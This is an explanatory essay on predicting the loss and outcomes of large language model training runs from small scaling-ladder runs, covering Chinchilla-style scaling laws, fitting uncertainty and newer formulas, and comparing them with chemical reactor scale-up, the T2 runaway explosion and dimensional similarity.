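# Forecasting Large AI Training Runs from Small Ones, Compared with Chemical Process Scale-Up

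## What is forecast, and why small trials are used

Before they train a large language model, developers usually train a series of small ones and extrapolate from them to predict the outcome of the large run, called the target run. Chemical engineers have long worked in much the same way. They try a process in laboratory glassware, then in a small working plant, and use the measurements to design the full-size plant. The analogy fails in places, but chemical engineering has a longer record of scaling up, including accidents, and AI developers, who also risk large sums based on small trials, can learn from it.

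### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. At each training step, the model predicts the next token at many places in a batch of text. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Large models train on trillions of tokens.

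The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. A model's loss is the average over a large body of text, preferably text not used in training. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero on ordinary writing because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

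Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a large and varied body of text. Post-training is everything after it. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies this rule to both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but for reinforcement learning it also counts the operations used to generate the answers.

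The rule assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts. Their layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, uses only the active parameters in the formula (those that a given token passes through) and adds a correction for the routing.

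*Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on two models that a single researcher built from scratch, provides a small example of how these quantities fit together. The larger model, Logos, is a mixture of experts with 10.23 billion parameters, of which 1.18 billion are active in one pass, and it runs every token through its layers twice. It was trained on about 1.02 trillion tokens: 805 billion in pretraining, 18 billion to extend the length of text it can handle, and 200 billion in supervised fine-tuning. By the rule of six, counting both passes, its training took about 1.4 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the scale and cost of AI development, puts the figure for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, or roughly 700 to 3,500 times as much.

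Users care about what the model can do, which developers measure with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Logos scored 67.5% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Unlike the loss, which averages small errors over every kind of text, a benchmark score counts right answers on one kind of task.

### Why the target run usually happens once

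The most obvious reason for using small trials is the cost of a full run. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $0.4 billion. A second attempt would cost the same amount and occupy the cluster for another three to five months. A developer therefore cannot try the run with two settings and keep the better result, or repeat it to find out how much of the outcome was luck.

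Developers have to base their choices on cheaper runs. MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* lists architecture, optimizer and training data among the things they must decide before committing to a model. These decisions make up the recipe, along with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A scaling ladder is a series of small models of increasing size, all trained with the same recipe so that their results can be extrapolated.

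Each experiment costs little, but together they are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate that 9.6% of it went into the final runs of released models. For two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong, they estimate 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). At these three companies, the rest of the R&D computing therefore cost about three to nine times as much as the final runs.

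These numbers are rough. The OpenAI total rests on investor documents reported in the press, a projection for the last quarter of the year, and a guess at how the company spread its research costs over time. MiniMax's share depends partly on an uncertain estimate for one model family, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, three companies of very different sizes show the same pattern, and the gap is wide. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

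The remainder also pays for synthetic training data, basic research and models that are never released to the public, so these shares don't show what forecasting alone costs. A single scaling ladder can use relatively little compute. If each model on it uses a tenth of the compute of the next one up, the smaller models together use about 11% as much as the target run. The total rises when developers repeat the ladder for every new idea and try many settings at each size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and found that 16 combinations of settings per size were too few to show any regular trend, and that they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

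### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A forecast of a training run can be an answer to any of four questions:

- What will the final loss be?
- What will the model score on a known benchmark?
- Will it have an ability that nobody tested for?
- Will the run finish without breaking down?

Claims that scaling is predictable rest mostly on evidence about the loss, which tends to fall smoothly as models and datasets grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters and tokens, and it can extend the trend to a larger model. In work described by MIT News, Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas drew on 485 existing models and more than a thousand such fits. They concluded that forecasters should expect an error of about 4% at best, because random variation between runs accounts for that much. They regard forecasts with errors of up to 20% as still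 useful for making decisions.

Benchmark scores change less predictably with model size than loss does. When a developer gives the same test to every model on the ladder, the scores may stay flat for several sizes and then jump, or get worse as models grow. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Even with a good loss forecast, the developer still has to work out what score a given loss implies on a given test.

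An untested ability has no curve to extend, because nobody has collected scores on the small models, and often nobody has thought of the test. Developers might accurately predict the final loss to three digits and still not know whether the model will be able to find security holes in software, for example, if they never tested for that. This matters especially for safety, because even an accurate forecast will leave out a harmful ability that no one looked for.

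Whether the run will finish is an engineering question, because chips fail, software has bugs, and the loss can suddenly shoot up during training. Anyone who forecasts with a scaling law assumes that the run will go to plan. *Think Twice* gives a mild example of a run that did not. The optimizer the researcher had configured never ran, and the model's attention layers trained with a different one (AdamW) for the whole of pretraining. The run finished and the models were usable, but a forecast based on the written recipe would not have described the run that took place.

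### From a one-litre flask to a nine-cubic-metre vessel

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes a case where the small trials went well. T2, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, wanted to make a petrol additive called MCMT. In 2000 and 2001 one of its owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which occasionally needed heating but never cooling. T2 then built a production plant around a second-hand 2,450-gallon reactor (about 9.3 cubic metres).

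The first full-size batch, in January 2004, gave off unexpected heat, and T2 added cooling to that step of the procedure. The reaction ran out of control in the fifth batch. The company kept changing the recipe between batches, declared the plant a success after the eleventh, and a year later made the batches a third larger. The reactor burst on 19 December 2007, during batch 175, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause.

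The chemistry was the same in both vessels, but the balance between generating heat and losing it had changed. HSE, the British safety regulator, describes thermal runaway as starting when a reaction generates heat faster than the surroundings carry it away. A reaction generates heat throughout its volume but loses it through the vessel wall. Plumb explains in *Hot Topic* that volume grows with the cube of a vessel's size, while surface area grows only with the square. Going from one litre to 9.3 cubic metres without changing the shape therefore leaves about a twentieth as much wall area per litre.

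Etchells's *Why Reactions Run Away* gives typical rates of heat loss. Laboratory glassware loses 3 to 6 watts per kilogram of contents for each degree the contents are hotter than their surroundings, while a reactor of 2.5 cubic metres loses about 0.5. In glassware that loses 5 watts per degree, a mixture giving off a steady 50 watts per kilogram settles 10 degrees above the room, and the chemist may hardly notice. In the large reactor, without added cooling, the mixture would have to get 100 degrees hotter than its surroundings to lose the same heat. Real mixtures usually react faster as they warm up, so the temperature may never settle.

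A chemical process usually goes through intermediate stages between the laboratory and the full-size plant, although the Board describes none at T2. Laboratory work establishes that the reaction is possible and finds good conditions for it. A pilot plant is a small working version of the process, built to supply data for designing the full-size plant. A demonstration plant, the last stage before the full-size plant, is larger than a pilot plant and uses industrial equipment to show that the process runs reliably and can be profitable. In petroleum processing, where reactors hold a bed of catalyst, the bed is typically under a litre in the laboratory, 1 to 100 litres in a pilot plant and 100 to 1,000 litres in a demonstration plant.

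Learning costs more at each stage. Gertenbach and Cooper (2009), in *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot*, quote Leo Baekeland, the inventor of Bakelite: "Commit your blunders on a small scale; make your profits on a large scale." Gertenbach and Cooper work for a company that designs and runs pilot plants, and not everyone shares their view of the need for such plants. Chaouki and Sotudeh-Gharebagh, in *Iterative scale-up method*, want to replace most piloting with computer models and smaller experiments. Gertenbach and Cooper also advise that a pilot plant should be a scaled-down version of the commercial plant, not a scaled-up version of the laboratory apparatus. This advice applies almost word for word to language models. Those on a scaling ladder are useful to the extent that they are small copies of the target model.

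T2 also shows a limit of the analogy. After the accident, the Board had the recipe tested in small sealed cells and found that above 390°F (199°C) a second, far more violent reaction began between the sodium in the mixture and the solvent. T2's own laboratory tests had never gone above 380°F (193°C), so a small trial at a higher temperature could have revealed the danger. Developers of language models have no equally direct way to put a small model into the conditions of a large one, and an ability that appears only at large scale may not show up in any of the smaller models on the ladder.

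A more basic difference is that chemical engineers know the governing physical equations. A reactor's temperature rises at a rate set by the heat the reaction produces minus the heat that escapes, and the heat escaping through the wall depends on the wall's area, how well it conducts heat, and the temperature difference across it. These relationships hold in both a flask and a tank, so an engineer who has measured the heat of the reaction can calculate the cooling a nine-cubic-metre vessel needs before anyone builds it. Scaling laws are mostly fitted curves. Researchers chose the formula because it matched the losses of earlier models, and no accepted theory predicts its constants for a new training recipe or the size at which it will stop holding.

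The advantage is real but limited. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* notes that temperature, pressure and concentration vary much more from place to place inside a large reactor than inside a small one. Equations that hold at every point can still be very hard to solve for the whole vessel. *Scale-up of Emulsion Polymerisation up to 100 L* says that scale-up has no standard recipe and that success often comes from experience and many mistakes.

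## How a loss forecast is fitted and extrapolated

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study of more than 400 language models at DeepMind. It gives the final loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the dataset become. The reducible loss is the sum of A/Nᵃ, which comes from the limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ, which comes from the limited amount of training text. A forecaster fits the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) to the losses of the small models, then puts the N and D of the target run into the formula.

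### From small runs to a formula

The developer first chooses several compute budgets, each a few times larger than the last, and trains models of several sizes at each. Because compute is about 6ND, a larger model gets fewer tokens at the same budget. With 10¹⁹ operations, a model of 100 million parameters can train on 16.7 billion tokens, one of 400 million on 4.2 billion, and one of 1.6 billion on only 1 billion. Under the 2024 constants given below, their losses would be 2.99, 2.94 and 3.17. The losses at one budget form a shallow U when plotted against model size, because the smallest model has too few parameters and the largest is trained on too little text. The lowest point of the U gives the best size for that budget, here about 260 million parameters, with a loss of 2.93.

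On logarithmic axes, the best model sizes for the different budgets fall close to a straight line. The developer can extend the line to the budget of the target run and read off the best size for that model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best size this way and also by training models of fixed sizes on varying numbers of tokens. Their third method was to fit the formula above to all the runs at once, and it is the only one of the three that forecasts the loss.

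No formula gives the five constants directly, so a program searches for them. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Ambiguous Fits*. The program starts from a guess, compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss for every run, and adjusts the constants to reduce the total error. It squares small errors but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so one bad run can't dominate the result. The search can stop at a mediocre answer, so the program repeats it from a grid of starting points (4,500 in the original procedure) and keeps the fit with the lowest total error.

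The extrapolation factor measures how far the forecast extends beyond the fitted runs. It is the compute of the target run divided by that of the largest run in the fit.

### How the loss falls with compute

The formula has two inputs, but a developer usually starts with one budget, C. If C = 6ND, then D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B(6N/C)ᵇ

The second term falls as N grows and the third rises. The lowest loss is where the slope is zero, which happens when

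aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ

At this point a 1% larger model would reduce the loss by exactly as much as 1% more data. Putting D = C/(6N) back into this condition gives

Nᵃ⁺ᵇ = (aA/bB) × (C/6)ᵇ

The best N therefore grows as C to the power b/(a + b), and the best D as C to the power a/(a + b). With these values in the formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the lowest loss a developer can reach with compute C is

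L = E + K/Cᵏ, where k = ab/(a + b)

and K combines the other constants. If a and b are equal, k is half of either, because the developer has to split each increase in compute between parameters and data. Hoffmann's constants give k = 0.155, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The irreducible loss stays where it is.

### Kaplan against Hoffmann

The power b/(a + b) determines how a developer should divide a larger compute budget between parameters and data, and the two most influential studies in the field gave different values for it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Lourie and colleagues blame this advice for a generation of models, including GPT-3, that had too little training text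 for their size.

Hoffmann and colleagues found two years later that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should make both about 3.2 times larger. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and four times as much data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Researchers now call the formula the Chinchilla law.

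The test showed which advice worked better, but not why the studies had disagreed. Two groups found the causes in 2024. Pearce and Song traced the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving the embeddings out of its parameter count. The embeddings are a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. In a model with eight layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this table holds about 26 million parameters, roughly as many as all the layers together. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, it holds less than 1% of the parameters. Leaving it out greatly lowers the count for small models but barely changes it for large ones, so the fitted line has the wrong slope.

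Porian and colleagues identified three other causes. Kaplan's team had left the last layer out of the compute count. Their warmup, the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, was too long for small models. They also had not adjusted the optimizer's settings to each model's size. All three problems most affect small models, which forecasters have to work with.

Lourie and colleagues later tried six ways of counting parameters on their own small models and got a reasonable scaling law from each. That doesn't necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, since a formula can match the measured losses well and still give the wrong optimal model size. Hoffmann's advice has held up better than Kaplan's. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found the advice robust.

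### Two fits of the same runs

Hoffmann's paper also contained a smaller disagreement. The first two methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the fitted formula implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the runs from a published chart, taking each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They excluded five runs with extremely little data for their model size, and the fit to the other 240 implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods.

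Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the original paper. It had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The averages were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also made the error bars far too narrow. They calculated that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 runs.

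The table gives results for two models under both sets of constants, with Hoffmann's unrounded. One model has 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, well within the range of the runs in the fit. The other is the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and needs about 30,000 times as much compute. In the first entry, for example, 400 million to the power 0.3392 is about 828, and 406.4/828 gives a parameter penalty of 0.491.

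| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| 400 million: parameter penalty | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| 400 million: data penalty | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| **400 million: loss** | **2.804** | **2.806** |
| 70 billion: parameter penalty | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| 70 billion: data penalty | 0.142 | 0.075 |
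| **70 billion: loss** | **1.921** | **1.974** |

The forecasts for the small model differ by less than 0.1%, because the refit's lower data penalty nearly offsets its higher irreducible loss, E. At 70 billion parameters, the penalties are smaller but the difference in E is unchanged, so the forecasts differ by 0.053, or almost 3%. For ever larger models, the difference between the forecasts would approach 0.124, the difference between the two values of E.

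By the refit, the 70-billion-parameter model has only 0.157 of reducible loss left, so a 3% reduction in loss, from 1.974 to 1.921, would take about ten times the compute.

Part of this gap comes from a programming error, so the gap is larger than two competent fits would normally produce. But Besiroglu and colleagues also report a fit that includes the five discarded runs, out of 245. Including them raises B sixfold, to 12,530, and E to 1.89. The forecast for the small model stays at 2.81, but the forecast for the large model rises by 0.04, to 2.01, which is nearly as big a change as the programming error caused.

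### Why the irreducible loss is hard to pin down

The fit uses only small runs, in which the reducible loss is still substantial. These runs determine the total loss well, but not how much of it is E, the part that won't fall with scale. A fit with a high E and a steep decline can match them as well as one with a low E and a gentle decline. In a very large run, the reducible loss is close to zero, so the forecast is little more than the estimate of E, the constant that the small runs determine worst.

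Lourie and colleagues showed this by fitting the formula several times to separate samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data and spread apart further out, and the estimates of the irreducible loss E varied widely. All the runs followed the same recipe, so the spread came from sampling alone. They conclude that an estimate of E isn't reliable until the losses have visibly begun to level off. Extrapolating by about a factor of ten in model size still worked well in their experiments.

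Uncertainty about the irreducible loss, E, can change a design decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements, pre-norm and post-norm, for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Post-norm did worse at every size tested. The fitted curves suggested it would overtake pre-norm at some larger size if each design had its own E, but not if both shared one value. Lourie and colleagues could not tell from the runs which assumption was right. They chose pre-norm because it did better at sizes near those tested, where the fits are most reliable, and was easier to tune.

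Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much forecasts can differ when they fit the same runs about equally well. They fitted the formula to four published ladders with roughly the standard procedure, searched for other constants that matched the runs equally well or better, and extended all these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard fits missed the minimum error by 2% to 180%. A better search would not remove all of it, since two fits to an artificial ladder still differed by a factor of 75 when both had errors within 1% of the minimum. They recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts that fit the data about equally well, and they provide an algorithm that computes guaranteed limits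 for that range.

The fitted value of E also depends on the formula. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law and a modified version of it to the same 302 runs. E, the irreducible loss, was 0.45 in the first fit and 0.03 in the second. None of the runs was near the point where the loss levels off, so the data could not determine E, and they do not conclude from the lower value that a model could predict text almost perfectly. It is safer to treat E as a constant that helps the curve fit than as a measurement of how unpredictable language is.

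### Choosing the small runs

Some of this uncertainty depends on which small runs the developer chooses. Developers often give every model on the ladder the same number of tokens per parameter, say 20. Then D = 20N in every run, and both penalties become powers of N. If a and b are nearly equal, as they are in the refit, no fit can separate the loss due to too few parameters from the loss due to too few tokens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows mathematically that A and B become harder to determine as a and b get closer, roughly in proportion to 1/(a − b)².

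This matters less if the target run has the same ratio as the ladder. The developer can then fit the one-input curve, L = E + K/Cᵏ, which Videau and colleagues describe as the usual practice at leading laboratories. They tested it on 112 of the highest-compute runs in a public collection, with a separate curve for each ratio. Its average error was 1.0%, against 2.3% for a single Chinchilla law fitted to all ratios. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting methods, reports that the Chinchilla law extrapolates loss better than a simple power law, so the ranking depends on how researchers set up the comparison. A developer can't use a curve fitted at one ratio to forecast loss at another.

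Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) give the broadest practical advice in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the study of 485 models mentioned earlier. They collected losses from more than 40 model families, left out the largest models in each family, and tried to predict those models' losses from the rest.

One finding was that forecasts are considerably more accurate when they are fitted to losses recorded during training as well as the final ones. Many researchers had avoided using these intermediate losses because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a model halfway through a long run differs from one that has finished a short run. Losses from the very beginning of training are erratic, and including them can make forecasts worse. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error exceeded 15% when the fit used all the data and fell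 to between 4% and 10% when it excluded the first 10 billion tokens.

Fitting to larger models generally gave better forecasts, but the effect was weak and irregular. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest with an error below 10%. A single unlucky run could spoil a fit, as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did even when the fit included larger models. Choshen and colleagues found no way to identify such a run in advance. They recommend using at least five models, preferably all of different sizes, because each additional model then provides information about scale and helps average out random variation between runs.

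Choshen and colleagues base their 4% limit on accuracy partly on studies in which runs with the same recipe but different random starting parameters differed in loss by up to 3.5%. They also found no widely adopted change to model design with a reported benefit below 4%. Careful experiments with one consistent recipe can give smaller errors. Videau and colleagues predicted the loss of held-out runs within the range of their data to about 0.3%, which would be impossible if chance alone changed every loss by several percent. A 4% error is also large for some purposes. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, it would be about half of the remaining reducible loss.

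Choshen and colleagues compared their forecasts with a naive baseline, which assumes that the target model will do no better than the best small model. The baseline's error averaged 18%, so a scaling law with an error of 15% is only slightly more accurate.

They also tested two shortcuts. The first is to borrow the constants for model size from another model family and train only one small model. This predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 1-billion-parameter models with an error below 1%, but the error was 37% for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model when the largest model in the fit had 8.7 billion parameters. The second is to start the target run and extrapolate its own loss curve, which can require completing up to 30% of the run. For a model as expensive as GPT-4.5, that would cost more than $100 million, although a developer who has already started the run could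 use the forecast to decide whether to continue.

### Newer formulas

The Chinchilla law has gaps that can't be fixed by fitting it to different runs. It treats the effects of model size and data as independent, and it leaves out batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment), the learning rate and repeated text. Four studies from 2026 try to fill these gaps, and all report better forecasts than the Chinchilla law on runs not used in the fit.

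Videau and colleagues made the smallest change. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power s:

L = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ˢ

With s = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. With any other value, the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model, as it did in Kaplan's original formula. The fitted value of s was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the paper's two main collections of runs. On the public collection, the new formula reduced the average error from 1.5% to 0.5% for models larger than any in the fit, from 2.0% to 0.9% for larger amounts of data, and only from 2.5% to 2.3% for runs with both more parameters and more data. On the paper's own collection, the error for runs with more of both fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Hoffmann's original runs, the new formula did about as well as the Chinchilla law.

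The change also saves compute. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas using only runs in which either the model or the amount of data was small, which took between a fifth and a tenth of the compute. On their own collection, the error for the largest runs rose to 14.6% with the Chinchilla law but only to 1.2% with their formula.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, deal with repeated text. Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text several times, but the Chinchilla law has no way to distinguish a repeated token from a new one. It also implies that a larger model is always better, while in practice a large model with little text may memorise it and do worse on anything else (overfitting). Their formula separates the number of distinct tokens, D, from the total number processed, T:

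L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = A/Nᵃ + B/Tᵇ + G × Nᶜ/Dᵈ

The last term in h is the penalty for overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks as the supply of distinct text increases. L₀ is the loss of an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. The predicted loss cannot exceed L₀, which is 10.37 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Bryant and Liu compared this formula with five others on nine datasets. For each dataset, they held out the runs with the most compute in one test and the runs with the most data in another. The formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, where the next-best formula's error was typically about 1.5 times as large. On Hoffmann's highest-compute runs, its error was about 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla law. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding a penalty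 for repeated data directly to the Chinchilla law.

These rankings depend partly on who does the fitting. Bryant and Liu tested Farseer, a formula with nine constants, and found it about three times as accurate as the Chinchilla law on the runs that used the most compute. Videau and colleagues tested it on the same public collection of runs and found it less accurate than the Chinchilla law for larger models and for more data, but they acknowledge that it may be harder to fit. The two teams also held back different runs for testing, which could explain part of the difference. Neither team tested the other's formula.

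*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) models training as a walk downhill in a bowl with infinitely many directions, some steep and some almost flat. A language model with N parameters can move only along the N steepest directions. Each step is slightly off course, and the batch size sets the amount of this noise. The loss then has four parts: the irreducible loss, the height left in directions the model can't move along, the height it has not yet had time to descend, and the effect of the noise. This formula resembles a chemical engineer's heat balance more than the other formulas do, because each term stands for a process. But the bowl is a simplified stand-in for a real network, and the formula's seven constants still come from fitting.

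Li and Maddison fitted both this model and the Chinchilla law to small runs and predicted runs with up to 1,000 times as much compute. They report errors on the scale used in fitting. Assuming the usual settings, these correspond to roughly 9% for the Chinchilla law and 2.5% for their model. The Chinchilla law fitted the small runs better but gave worse forecasts, although the two performed similarly up to an extrapolation factor of about 20. The experiments used a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens, and the largest test run used about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the result is better evidence about extrapolating a long way than about extrapolating to commercial models.

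In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) use a formula for only part of the forecast. They first fit a Chinchilla law, then train a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict how far each run will deviate from it. The model's input describes the run, including its architecture, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. They trained it on records of 3,225 runs from two public projects, using only models below 430 million parameters, and tested it on larger ones with up to ten times the compute. Its average error was more than 20% lower than the Chinchilla law's on one project's runs and more than 40% lower on the other's.

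The comparison favours Zhang and colleagues' method, because many of the test runs had deliberately poor settings. The Chinchilla law assumes a good learning rate and gives the same forecast when the rate is bad. A developer who has already tuned the target run well might gain less from the method. Zhang and colleagues expect it to fail on a completely new architecture or dataset unless it is first trained further on runs of that kind.

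## Similarity in chemical engineering and why it is never complete

Developers who forecast a large model's loss have to fit a curve to results from small models and extend it. Chemical engineers can, in principle, predict how a large vessel will behave directly from measurements on a small one, because two vessels that match in certain ratios behave alike. This condition is called similarity. When a chemical reaction takes place in the vessel, engineers can match only some of the ratios, so they have to decide which ones matter.

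### Dimensional analysis

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much power P a stirrer needs. For a tank of a given shape, P depends on the stirrer's diameter d, its speed n in revolutions per second, and the liquid's density ρ and viscosity μ (its resistance to flow). Testing every combination of ten values of each would take 10,000 experiments.

Most of these experiments are unnecessary, because a physical law can't depend on the units people measure in. The engineer can use d as the unit of length, the time of one revolution (1/n) as the unit of time, and the mass of a cube of liquid with sides of length d (ρd³) as the unit of mass. In these units, the diameter, speed and density all equal 1. Power is mass × length² / time³, so its unit is ρn³d⁵. Viscosity is mass / (length × time), so its unit is ρnd². Only the power and the viscosity can still vary, and one must be a function of the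 other:

P/(ρn³d⁵) = f(μ/(ρnd²))

The left side is the power number. Engineers usually invert the fraction on the right to get the Reynolds number, ρnd²/μ. Both numbers are dimensionless, so they have the same value in metres or feet. Working with these two numbers instead of the original variables reduces the experiments needed from 10,000 to ten.

The general rule is the Buckingham pi theorem, which the American physicist Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. The number of dimensionless numbers needed equals the total number of quantities in the law minus the number that have independent dimensions. Quantities have independent dimensions when no combination of the others has the same units as any one of them. Here, three of the five quantities have independent dimensions, so two dimensionless numbers are needed. The theorem does not give the function f, which has to come from experiment or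 theory.

Ain Sonin's lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply the method to an elastic ball that leaves a round imprint on whatever it hits. The ratio of the imprint's width to the ball's diameter depends only on the material's stiffness relative to the force of the impact and on how much the material bulges sideways when squeezed. To predict the imprint of a rubber ball five metres across that hits the pavement at 10 metres per second, an engineer can throw a five-centimetre ball of the same rubber at the same speed. Both quantities are then the same for the two balls, so the engineer can conclude that the large imprint is 100 times as wide as the small one without knowing f, the function that relates the ratio to these quantities.

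This works only if the list of quantities is complete. Sonin shows that leaving out the ball's stiffness gives the absurd result that the imprint doesn't depend on the ball's speed. Including an irrelevant quantity does less harm because it only adds experiments. Gravity may also belong on the list. It would add a third number, gD/V², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, D the ball's diameter and V its speed. This number is about 0.5 for the large ball and 0.005 for the small one, so the test is accurate only if gravity has little effect on the imprint.

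### Four kinds of similarity and five numbers

The classic treatment of scale-up is Johnstone and Thring's 1957 textbook, *Pilot Plants, Models, and Scale-up Methods in Chemical Engineering*. It distinguishes several kinds of similarity, of which four matter here:

- **Geometric:** every length in the large vessel is the same multiple of the matching length in the small one.
- **Kinematic:** the liquid flows in the same pattern, with speeds at matching points in a fixed ratio.
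- **Thermal:** temperature differences between matching points are in a fixed ratio.
- **Chemical:** concentration differences between matching points are in a fixed ratio.

Strictly, each kind of similarity requires the ones before it. Concentrations depend on reaction rates, which depend on temperature, and the flow carries heat and reactants around the vessel.

Two vessels of the same shape are similar if certain dimensionless numbers, each comparing two effects, are the same in both. In the table, v is a typical speed of the liquid, L a typical length, σ the surface tension, and k the rate constant of a simple reaction (the fraction of the reactant used up per second). The last column shows how the speed would have to change to keep each number the same in a vessel ten times as long, with the same liquid at the same temperature.

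| Number | Formula | What it compares | Speed needed at 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds | ρvL/μ | inertia with viscosity | 10 times lower |
| Froude | v²/(gL) | inertia with gravity | 3.2 times higher |
| Weber | ρv²L/σ | inertia with surface tension | 3.2 times lower |
| Péclet | vL/α | transport by flow with transport by diffusion | 10 times lower |
| Damköhler | kL/v | flow time with reaction time | 10 times higher |

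The Péclet number has two versions, and *FMEnets* (2025), a study of reactor design, uses both. For heat, α is the rate at which heat spreads through still liquid, and for a dissolved substance it is the diffusion coefficient. Definitions of the Damköhler number also vary. *From Columns to Heaps* (2026), a paper on scaling up reactors packed with solid particles, divides the reaction time by the flow time, the reverse of the form in the table.

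No single stirrer speed satisfies the last column. The conflict between the Reynolds and Damköhler numbers is especially hard to avoid, because multiplying them together cancels the speed and leaves ρkL²/μ. With the same liquid and reaction, this quantity depends only on size, and it is 100 times as large in a vessel ten times as long.

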